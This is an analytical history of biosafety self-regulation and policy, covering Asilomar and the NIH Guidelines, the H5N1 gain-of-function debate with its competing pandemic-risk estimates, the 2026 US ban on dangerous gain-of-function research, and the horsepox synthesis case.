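Nobody enforced the moratorium or inspected laboratories to check compliance. Berg and Maxine Singer write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that everyone observed it, and Grace agrees in *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Berg and Singer helped organise the conference that followed, so they are not neutral witnesses. But there is no known violation, and at least one scientist, Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, publicly pledged to stop experiments he had already begun. Cheating would have brought little reward, because scientists get credit for a discovery only by publishing it. The claim that everyone observed the moratorium is probably close to the truth for university laboratories.

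### Four days at Asilomar

The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives the most detailed account. Donald Fredrickson became director of NIH after the conference and issued its guidelines, so he too had a stake in the story. Berg chose the guests, about 90 from the United States and 60 from 12 other countries. Sixteen journalists also came, on condition that they file nothing until the conference ended.

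The scientists disagreed sharply about how much restriction the work needed. A working group on bacteria proposed detailed controls. A group on animal viruses thought existing rules for cancer viruses would be enough for most experiments, but one member, Andrew Lewis, wrote a dissent asking for more caution. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the moratorium without the controls the bacteria group had proposed.

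Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, proposed biological containment. Scientists would work with bacteria and viruses so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. Safety would depend less on every worker being careful.

On the third evening, lawyers explained what might happen if recombinant DNA hurt someone, including lawsuits and regulation by the labour department. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to reach an agreement of their own. The organisers wrote a statement overnight. Berg had hoped to avoid a series of votes, but he eventually asked for a show of hands. Only four or five people opposed the statement, including Watson and another signatory of the letter, Stanley Cohen, who objected that he had not seen the final wording.

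The published version, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, is built on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It set out four levels:

| Level | Intended for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Experiments with hazards that scientists can assess and expect to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
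| Low | New kinds of organism that seem no more harmful than the original | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | Organisms that might cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air from flowing out, weakened hosts |
| High | Organisms that might do severe harm | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste, thoroughly tested weakened hosts |

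Some experiments remained off limits, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or with toxin genes. For the rest, the scheme could only be as good as the estimates of risk, which the organisers conceded in their statement would be "difficult and intuitive at first". As Fredrickson points out, some of the experiments that seemed dangerous were the ones that could show whether the danger was real. The organisers chose to start with strict rules and revise them as evidence came in.

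### The NIH Guidelines

The day after the conference, a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. NIH issued its full Guidelines in mid-1976. They assigned each type of experiment a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological one, from EK1 to EK3, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. EK2 required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

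A litre of dense culture can hold about a trillion of the weakened bacteria, and about 10,000 would survive if someone poured it down a drain. This is one reason the rules also required physical barriers. According to Grace, the bacteria also turned out to be hardier than their designers had believed.

The public argument grew after Asilomar, as members of Congress drafted bills and local residents objected to new laboratories. Congress never passed a law on the research, but Grace reports that the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own temporary ban and then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. The National Library of Medicine's statement that no federal, state or local proposal became law is therefore too sweeping. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, a television interviewer asked Berg in March 1977 about his decision to speak out. "In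 that time and place it was the right thing to do," he said, but he didn't know whether he would do it again.

In 1977, scientists at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous pathogen. NIH did not substantially relax its guidelines until the end of 1978. By 1995, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and some high schools were teaching them.

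### Did it work?

Berg and Singer argue that Asilomar worked. Scientists obeyed a voluntary halt, governments adopted the rules that followed, and the rules were loosened as fears faded. Researchers then did millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Grace adds that Asilomar improved general laboratory safety, because many molecular biologists had come from other fields and had never learned to handle microbes properly. Some still pipetted cultures by mouth. Better habits would have prevented ordinary infections whether or not recombinant DNA was dangerous.

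The lack of disasters is poor evidence that the rules prevented any, because the feared hazard was apparently very small and the same millions of experiments would probably have been safe under weaker rules. Critics such as Watson could reasonably say that the halt delayed useful work for nothing. But a precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out not to exist, and in 1974 nobody had the data to rule it out.

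It is also unclear how well the rules would have worked against a severe hazard. Grace imagines an organism that escapes about once a month, and safety rules that halve the chance of escape. The rules would halve the harm if the organism caused a brief stomach ache, but if a single escape could destroy civilisation, they would only delay the disaster by about a month. Matching containment to risk therefore works best for accidents that people can survive and learn from.

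### What the scientists left out

In *Genetic Alchemy*, his 1982 history, Sheldon Krimsky complained that the participants mainly assessed experiments they wanted to do, and ignored commercial uses and deliberate misuse. The organisers had excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. Berg and Singer say they chose to leave out ethics because there was too little time and the applications were still speculative. That is a fair defence of leaving out human genetic engineering, which was far off in 1975.

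That defence is weaker for leaving out weapons. Soviet leaders had already decided to build a weapons program around genetic engineering, and five Soviet scientists attended the conference. Two came from the institute directed by Yuri Ovchinnikov, who had promoted the program, although this doesn't show that they knew about it. A session on weapons was unlikely to have exposed a secret program, however. One working group warned of military uses and recommended a treaty against them, and the BWC took effect a month later. Leaving out weapons probably changed little, but it means that Asilomar offers no evidence about how to restrain people who intend harm.

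Critics also object to who made the decisions. During the conference, the activist group Science for the People circulated a letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own. Green, one of the lawyers, recalls in *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking* that he was one of only five nonscientists invited. Many of the scientists wanted to keep legislators out, and most had an interest in continuing the research. Pollack later admitted that he would probably have explained away his own worries if his work had been at stake.

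The historian J. Benjamin Hurlbut argues, in an essay excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, that this kind of self-regulation wins public acquiescence for a while but eventually breeds "reactive distrust". *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, likewise warns against using a mythical version of Asilomar as the model for decisions about gene editing. Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016) examines the rise and fall of the controls in the United States and Britain. In her wider work, she has argued that commercial and political pressure helped bring the controls down, as well as new evidence about safety.

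These are good objections to the process, but they don't show that legislators would have made better rules. NIH was able to relax its Guidelines within a few years, whereas a law might have stayed in force long after the fears had faded. But if the evidence had shown the research to be more dangerous than expected, the same scientists would have had to tighten the rules on their own work, and we don't know whether they would have.

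### Why the halt held

Much of the field could fit into one conference hall. NIH funded most of the American work, so it could later enforce the Guidelines by withholding money. The moratorium covered only some experiments, partly because the scientists who proposed it wanted others to accept it. It lasted about seven months, whereas the US funding pause that began in 2014 lasted three years. Scientists who complied lost some time but could expect to resume their work.

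There was also little money to be made from recombinant DNA yet. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, notes that company representatives attended Asilomar, but no company was selling a product made with the technique. Berg believes that the prospect of such products later made people lose interest in a ban. The Guidelines did not bind private firms that took no NIH money. Grace reports that firms followed them anyway, more strictly than most universities did, because they had more money for safety and strong reasons to avoid trouble. The Guidelines did not constrain Soviet weapons scientists, who received no NIH grants and did not fear American lawsuits.

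### Mirror-image bacteria

In February 2025, about 300 people from six continents returned to Asilomar for the 50th anniversary, according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* in the Los Angeles Review of Books. Among other subjects, they discussed mirror life, on which another group of scientists had recently called for restraint.

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. The scientists, some of whom had previously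 hoped to make mirror cells themselves, advised against creating a mirror bacterium unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, and the group thought it would take at least a decade. Many biologists welcomed the warning. Sceptics questioned whether the organism would find enough food it could digest, and some chemists worried that restrictions would extend to mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs. The group had said work on these molecules should continue.

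If the group is right about the danger, Asilomar's graded containment would be a poor answer, because one escape might be irreversible. Not building the organism makes more sense. Hardly anyone would have to abandon an experiment now, but researchers would have to hold back for decades, across countries with different funders. Asilomar is a weak precedent for that, because Grace found no sign that its participants prepared for dangers 15 or more years away.

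### NIH's proposed replacement

On 19 August 2026, NIH proposed to replace the Guidelines, which still apply only to research with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. They can therefore cover a harmless modified bacterium but not a dangerous natural one. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the rules to biomedical laboratory research with any biological hazard to people, including natural pathogens and toxins. The policy would also cover research funded by other sources at any institution that receives NIH money. It would no longer cover genetically modified plants.

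According to NIH's (2026) comparison of the old and new rules, laboratories would have to report all confirmed or potential laboratory-acquired infections, releases that might endanger the community, and any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4. One or a few members of an institution's safety committee could approve some low-risk research without the full committee. Institutions would also have to post every incident report on a public website, including reports of minor accidents that they need not send to NIH. Outsiders currently have to request the reports under freedom-of-information law. CITI Program's *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy*, a summary from a training provider, adds that a proposed centre would analyse the incident data.

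This would supply some of the information missing from the record of laboratory accidents, though publishing every small mistake might make staff more reluctant to admit mistakes. Comments closed on 19 October, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version. Like the 1976 Guidelines, it would rely on NIH's power to withhold money. A private company that takes no NIH money would still be free to ignore the rules, though NIH asked for ideas on how to encourage institutions it does not fund to comply voluntarily.

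## The H5N1 experiments and the US funding pause of 2014 to 2017

The scientists at Asilomar argued mostly about experiments that nobody had done yet. When a similar argument about bird flu began in 2011, two laboratories had already made the viruses that worried people.

H5N1 influenza had devastated bird populations and killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu spreads among people. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, both groups wanted to identify genetic changes that health officials could watch for in wild viruses.

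The H5N1 experiments were gain-of-function research, a term that covers any work that gives an organism a new or stronger property. The breadth of the term has confused the debate, because most of this work is harmless and the dispute is only over the small part that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

### Redaction, reversal and a voluntary halt

Fouchier called his result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. The virus might escape in an accident, and both groups were about to publish papers that could help someone else recreate it.

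The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government and can only make recommendations, reviewed the two papers. In December 2011, it advised the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that nobody had previously withheld publicly funded results at this stage because of possible misuse.

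In March 2012, the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and changed its mind. According to Epstein's *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025), it voted unanimously to recommend publishing one paper in full and 12 to 6 to recommend the same for the other. The new version of Fouchier's paper made clearer that ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died. Both papers were published in full by the end of June.

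Thirty-nine flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed in January 2012 to stop this kind of H5N1 work for 60 days. They extended the moratorium several times and ended it after a year. As at Asilomar, the people who wanted to do the experiments decided when to resume them.

The controversy revealed that the US government had no general policy on research that might create a pandemic pathogen. In March 2012, it introduced extra scrutiny for federally funded projects that combined any of 15 listed agents with any of seven listed effects, such as greater transmissibility. The policy would have covered both H5N1 projects, but it held research that might start a pandemic to no higher standard than research with much smaller risks.

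A stricter framework for H5N1 followed in February 2013. Epstein thinks its most important condition is that a virus made in the laboratory must be one that could also evolve naturally, which he calls the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a virus would never appear in nature, studying it protects hardly anyone, and the laboratory that made it is the only likely source of an outbreak.

### The pause of October 2014

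In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories disclosed the mishaps with anthrax, bird flu and forgotten smallpox vials. None involved enhanced viruses, but they made it harder to argue that the best laboratories don't make serious mistakes. A group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group asked for a halt to creating potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such work was essential and could be done safely.

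On 17 October 2014, the White House paused new federal funding for projects that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. The pause did not cover disease surveillance or ordinary studies of natural strains. The head of a funding agency could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security.

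Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, wrote that officials had identified "some 18" NIH projects that might fit the description. In December 2017, Francis Collins, then NIH director, said the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. So the pause stopped only about half of the affected projects for the full three years.

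The pause also applied only to federal funding. The government asked scientists with existing grants or private funding to stop voluntarily, but had no power over work that other countries paid for. Fouchier's research, for example, was funded by both the European Union and the NIH. In Scientific American, Lipsitch acknowledged that the US was not the only funder of such research, but he expected other countries to watch what the US did.

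### How likely was a pandemic?

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, supported the pause. To show that someone could estimate the risk, they made an illustrative calculation for work on a deadly, transmissible flu virus:

1. American laboratories registered to handle the most dangerous pathogens had reported four infections at BSL-3 in about 2,044 laboratory-years. That is roughly a 0.2 percent chance of an infection per laboratory per year.
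2. Models of flu outbreaks suggested that an infected worker would start a global epidemic with a probability between 5 and 60 percent. Multiplying this by 0.2 percent gives a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.
3. Past flu pandemics had infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population, then about 7 billion. If the virus killed between 1 and 60 percent of those infected, the toll would be between about 20 million and 1.6 billion.
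4. Multiplying the chance of a pandemic by the toll gives an expected 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year.

These figures come from Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby, Moratorium on Research*, which corrects the understated tolls in the original article. An expected toll is an average over many possible years, including nearly all in which nobody outside the laboratory would die and a very few in which there would be a catastrophe.

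Lipsitch and Inglesby also used accident data from NIH's own infectious disease laboratories, which had recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of BSL-3 work. That is about a 1 percent chance of infection per full-time worker per year. At that rate, the expected toll is between 10,000 and about 10 million deaths per worker-year.

They noted that their numbers might be too high, because most of this research takes place in laboratories with more protection than ordinary BSL-3, and because a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. The numbers might also be too low, since the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other biosafety levels, and some countries have weaker safety standards than the US. The calculation left out theft and deliberate misuse.

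### Fouchier's reply

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier objected that average accident rates are a poor guide to the risk at a laboratory like his. His staff worked with the virus only inside airtight cabinets, and in pairs when handling animals. They were vaccinated against H5N1. After any possible exposure, they took antiviral drugs and then had to go into quarantine.

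Because none of the reported American infections involved a virus, he put the chance of infection below 1 in 70,000 per worker-year. He divided that figure by 10 for the cabinets, training and other precautions, then reduced it by 65 percent for vaccination and by another 80 percent for the drugs. He also cut the chance of further spread by a factor of 100 because treated workers would shed less virus, by another factor of 100 for quarantine, and by a factor of 2 because the virus was adapted to ferrets.

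| Per full-time worker per year | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of infection | About 1 in 100 | Less than 1 in 10 million |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5 to 60 percent | 0.00025 to 0.003 percent |
| Chance of both | 0.05 to 0.6 percent | At most about 3 in a trillion |

Fouchier concluded that a laboratory with ten workers would have an infection that spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of about two billion. Different accident records account for a factor of about 700, and Fouchier's assumptions about his precautions and his virus account for the rest.

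Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, called Fouchier's factors of 10 and 100 arbitrary. They also pointed out that many workers in the accident records had already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so he was partly counting the same protection twice. Finding no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years doesn't show that the rate is close to zero. The rule used earlier for years without a biological attack gives an upper bound of about 3/2,044, or 0.15 percent a year, not much below the 0.2 percent that Lipsitch and Inglesby had used.

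Their best argument was about human error. In three recent accidents at the CDC, workers had sent dangerous material out of high containment because they thought it was harmless or did not know what it contained. People exposed in the receiving laboratory would not have had Fouchier's cabinets or quarantine. Fouchier's multiplication is valid only if each precaution still helps when the others fail, but a mislabelled sample bypasses all of them. If such a mistake infects someone once in a million worker-years, and the infection has a 5 percent chance of spreading, the chance of an outbreak is 1 in 20 million per worker-year, more than 10,000 times Fouchier's highest figure.

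Fouchier had a stronger case when he questioned the death toll. The 60 percent fatality rate comes from confirmed cases, and doctors may have missed many people with mild infections. Lipsitch and Inglesby doubted that doctors had missed very many, but agreed that the question was not settled.

Fouchier also argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this would make the experiments less useful as well as less dangerous. If only one in four ferret-adapted strains were dangerous to people, the risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate, but three out of four warnings based on such strains would be false alarms. Fouchier answered that scientists can still learn from ferrets how flu spreads, provided they check the results before applying them to people. That is a reasonable defence of the experiments as basic science,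 but it weakens the claim that they help officials predict the next pandemic.

Fouchier was probably right that his laboratory was safer than average, but nobody can know that any laboratory is as safe as he claimed his was. Even if Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate were 100 times too high, the expected toll would still be 20 deaths per laboratory-year, so the research would need substantial benefits to justify it.

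Those benefits have to be compared with what other research could achieve for the same money. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, argue that scientists should endanger human life only for benefits they can't get by safer means. It is easier to show that the H5N1 experiments produced knowledge than to show that they met this standard.

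### The commissioned study

At a public meeting in December 2014, Fouchier said he would rather have no numbers than "ridiculous numbers". The government nevertheless commissioned a risk-benefit study from a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, which delivered it in April 2016. Gryphon partly agreed with Fouchier, finding the data on human error in laboratories too poor to predict how often accidents would cause infections. It therefore mainly compared altered viruses with natural ones.

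Gryphon concluded that most gain-of-function experiments would add little to the risk of working with dangerous natural strains, but that a few kinds, such as making coronaviruses more transmissible, could add a lot. It also found that some of the research had benefits that would be hard to get in other ways. The study helped narrow the dispute to a small set of experiments, but it did not settle whether a pandemic from one of them was a realistic danger.

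In May 2016, the NSABB likewise recommended extra review for only a small part of gain-of-function research. A project would need this review if the pathogen that scientists expected to produce was likely to spread widely among people and cause serious disease, whichever pathogen they started with. Some researchers objected that nobody can know the result of an experiment in advance, but Epstein points out that a review that waited for the result would come too late.

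### Four reviews in seven years

In January 2017, the White House told government departments how to set up reviews along these lines. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, issued its framework that December and ended the pause for its own funding. A panel from across the department would examine proposals flagged by NIH or another HHS agency.

According to Epstein, the panel had reviewed only four projects by 2025. The pause had frozen two of them, and HHS approved both in 2018 after changes meant to reduce the risks and increase the benefits. HHS funded only the less dangerous parts of a third project, submitted in 2019, and rejected a fourth in 2024.

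This surprised people who had helped to write the policy. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of the 361 who answered said their institutions did research that might create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, the category the panel was supposed to review. Several of the 63 may have worked at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the definition. Unless this explains the high count, most of the relevant research never reached the panel.

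Funding agencies had a lot of discretion over which of the projects they wanted to fund had to go to review. NIH, for example, decided that neither the pause nor the 2017 framework covered coronavirus research it was funding at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. It did require the researchers to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIH says the viruses in that project were too different from the COVID-19 virus to have produced it.

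The panel also did most of its work out of public view. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) asked HHS to publish its reviews in advance and to require approval from senior officials for such experiments.

### Did the pause change anything?

The pause was mostly a delay for the two best-known research programs. The projects HHS approved in 2018 belonged to Kawaoka and Fouchier, whose experiments had started the controversy.

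But the pause may have had a larger effect on less famous work. If Collins's figures are right, 11 of the 21 halted projects never got an exemption, and only two of those later went through the HHS review. The other nine may have dropped the risky parts, found other funding, or fallen outside the narrower 2017 definition. Scientists may also have avoided proposing such experiments because they expected trouble. Nobody has published a count that separates these possibilities.

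Lipsitch and Inglesby's numbers give a rough upper limit on what the pause achieved. If each of the eleven projects would have occupied one laboratory, stopping them for three years prevented 33 laboratory-years of work. At a risk of 0.01 to 0.1 percent per laboratory-year, the pause would have avoided a 0.3 to 3 percent chance of a pandemic. The actual benefit was smaller, because many of the projects would not have produced a deadly virus that spreads easily among people, and some of the risk returned when work resumed. By Fouchier's numbers, the benefit was close to zero.

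The pause led to a better definition of dangerous research, and the review that followed kept at least some of that research from receiving federal money. But the pause probably delayed more work than it prevented, because the panel examined so little.

### From the 2024 policy to a ban

In May 2024, the Biden administration combined the existing rules into one policy, to take effect a year later. Epstein notes that the policy left out the "No Blue Sky" principle, so officials could in theory have approved work on a virus that had almost no chance of arising outside the laboratory. The policy also still applied only to government-funded research.

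On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to replace the policy within 120 days. In the same order, he called for new rules on DNA screening and told agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research until a replacement was in place. In July, NIH announced that it was suspending funding for 40 projects. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, reports that even opponents of such research criticised the list, which included projects on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public but almost none on viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, accused NIH's virology staff of failing to report their own projects.

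The new policy was due by 2 September 2025. The White House approved it on 20 July 2026 and released it on 28 July, almost 11 months late.

### What the 2026 policy bans

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research at home and abroad. Research falls under the ban if it could have "significant negative societal consequences" and if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these outcomes:

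- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

The policy has no list of pathogens, and its ban extends to creating mirror organisms. Purely computational work, including using AI to design new organisms, remains eligible for funding unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has designated as a concern. The policy also bars funding for life sciences research in those countries.

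Research that only "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes can still get funding after a review. The lead scientist must state in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps assess the risks and plan changes to the experiments. A single independent board serving all federal agencies then has about 90 days to make a recommendation, or 30 days in urgent cases. The board may also check up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work was not a concern. Under the 2017 framework, the panel saw only what funding agencies sent it, so these checks could be an important improvement.

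Scientists who unexpectedly get a dangerous result must stop and report it within 24 hours. Those who break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Institutions that make false statements may also face claims under a federal anti-fraud law, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

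Privately funded research remains the largest gap. An institution that receives federal life sciences funding must report any such research it does with other money, but the ban doesn't stop that research. A company with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar reviews, though refusing could hurt its chances of getting federal money later. According to the policy, stopping all such work in the US would take a new law.

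### Supporters and critics

NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, argues that some research is too dangerous to do at all, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed the H5N1 experiments, writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's are now prohibited. In a later essay (2026), he challenges critics to name one diagnostic test, drug or vaccine that such research has helped to develop.

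The American Society for Microbiology says the banned categories are so broad that the policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that the society's chief strategy officer would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. In a newspaper article that Wain-Hobson quotes, W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff warn that expertise disappears when laboratories close.

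The evidence on the experiments' benefits is thin. The CDC has said it sent teams to Cambodia because H5N1 viruses there had genetic changes known from the ferret experiments. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied in 2015 that nobody knew whether those viruses were really more dangerous than others. They added that the 2009 pandemic virus lacked a change that experts treated as a warning sign, so checking for that change could have given false reassurance.

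The critics' complaint about breadth is more convincing. Scientists who study drug resistance, or who adapt a virus to infect mice to test a vaccine, may produce one of the seven outcomes without creating any danger of a pandemic. The condition about serious consequences should exclude harmless cases, but someone has to judge whether it is met. It is also a matter of opinion whether a project poses a "substantial risk" of a bad outcome, which means a ban, or only a potential one, which means a review. The list of 40 suspended projects suggests that officials can apply such definitions too broadly and too narrowly at the same time. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective, published criteria.

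Agencies could supply these in their implementation guidance, which they were supposed to give research institutions within 120 days (by 17 November 2026) according to one passage in the policy, or 180 days (mid-January 2027) according to another. On 14 November, NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) described the guidance as still to come. Research that NIH had flagged under the 2025 order was to stay paused until both the guidance and the new review board were in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

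## The synthesis of horsepox virus in 2017

The 2026 US policy has a rule against recreating extinct agents. In a well-known earlier case, a Canadian laboratory used DNA it had bought to rebuild horsepox, an apparently extinct relative of the smallpox virus. It had done so by November 2016, and the news became public in 2017. Horsepox doesn't make people ill, but the experiment suggested that someone could rebuild the smallpox virus too, without a sample.

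### The controls on smallpox virus

The CDC in Atlanta and VECTOR in Siberia are still the only laboratories that officially hold the smallpox virus (variola). A WHO committee reviews all research with the live virus, and WHO is supposed to inspect both sites every two years. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists visits to VECTOR in November 2025 and to the CDC in April and May 2026, but none to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm, more transparency* (Inglesby, 2018) points out that no other pathogen is under such strict global oversight.

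WHO also has rules on smallpox DNA. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), no laboratory outside the two repositories may hold more than 20 percent of the virus's genome, and nobody may try to produce live virus from DNA. Miller reports in *7 recommendations on smallpox* that the 20 percent limit caused some controversy when WHO's advisers proposed it, because it would let laboratories around the world work with fairly large fragments. These rules are recommendations, so they bind scientists only where a government has put them into national law. Canada, for example, has made possessing the virus a crime.

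In 1996, governments agreed to destroy the stocks of smallpox virus in June 1999, but they kept postponing the destruction because some scientists wanted the virus for research on vaccines and drugs. In 2024, WHO's member states endorsed keeping the stocks, with another review due by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

All this assumes that the virus exists only in known stocks. That was never entirely safe to assume, since a government might have kept a secret stock or a laboratory might have forgotten an old one. The vials found near Washington in 2014 included a strain that scientists had not seen before. Inspectors can at least search for an old stock, but they have none to search for if a laboratory makes the virus from scratch.

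### Earlier syntheses

Scientists in New York State announced in 2002 that they had made live poliovirus using only its published genetic sequence. Polio still existed in nature, so anyone who wanted the virus had other ways to get it. In 2005, American researchers reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which had disappeared. Nelson writes in *Engineered Pathogens* that the 1918 pandemic killed 50 to 100 million people and that the virus's complete sequence is freely available online.

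The smallpox virus has a much larger genome than either of these, so one could still hope that it was too hard to synthesize. In 2014, WHO's member states asked for an expert assessment. WHO's *The Independent Advisory Group on Public Health Implications of Synthetic Biology Technology* (2015) concluded that scientists could now recreate the virus and that the risk of smallpox returning "can never be fully eradicated." It added that destroying the two remaining stocks would no longer be irreversible.

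The possibility of synthesizing smallpox virus weakens the case for destroying the smallpox stocks, because destruction can't guarantee that the virus is gone. It also weakens the case for keeping them, because scientists could remake the virus if they ever needed it.

### What the Canadian group did

David Evans led the work at the University of Alberta with his colleague Ryan Noyce. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a New York company, paid for it and announced in March 2017 that it was developing a smallpox vaccine based on horsepox. ContagionLive's *Orthopoxvirus Synthesis* puts the cost at $100,000 and the time at several months. These figures are a poor guide to what a beginner would need, because Evans's laboratory already had the equipment and long experience with this family of viruses.

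The aim was to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. The vaccine used to eradicate the disease killed one or two people in every million vaccinated, according to WHO's advisers. Historical evidence suggests that early smallpox vaccines came from horses, so it was reasonable to think that horsepox might protect people.

It is less clear that the group had to synthesise the virus. Evans said there was no other way to get it, but NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety* (2018) reported that the CDC had a strain of horsepox and said it would have been willing to share it. Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, write that synthesis also gave them "commercial freedom to operate", so lack of a sample was not their only reason.

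### Who could have refused?

Several bodies looked at the project or the resulting paper, most of them after the virus existed.

| Reviewer | What it considered | When | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Alberta biosafety officers | Safety of the laboratory work | Before the experiment | Could withhold approval |
| WHO's smallpox committee | A report on the finished work | After the experiment | None, because horsepox is not smallpox |
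| Four Canadian federal agencies | The draft paper, at the authors' request | After the experiment | Unclear |
| Two leading journals | The paper | After the experiment | Could reject the paper, and did |
| *PLOS ONE*'s dual-use committee | Risks and benefits of publication | After the experiment | Could advise against publication, but supported it |

The university could have stopped the experiment, but its biosafety officers were responsible for protecting staff, neighbours and local animals from an accident, and by that standard the project was easy to approve. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), one of several opinion pieces *PLOS Pathogens* later ran on the case, notes that nobody disputes that assembling the virus was physically harmless. The danger, which was global, was that other people might use what the group had learned.

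Evans sat on WHO's smallpox committee. He and Noyce say they had told WHO about their research interests, but according to Inglesby, nobody asked for the committee's approval, and the committee learned of the experiment only after it was finished. Evans told WHO that the Canadian authorities "may not have fully appreciated the significance" of some steps that might have needed approval.

American rules did not apply either. NTI points out that they did not cover privately funded research or research abroad, and that horsepox was not on the list of agents that triggered a dual-use review.

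By August 2017, two journals had rejected the horsepox paper, according to Defense One's *It’s Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* (2017), and at least some of the refusals were partly about security. *PLOS ONE* sent the paper to a committee of editors and outside experts. Several scientists and public health specialists wrote to the publisher to object. The committee unanimously supported publication, however, and the paper came out on 19 January 2018.

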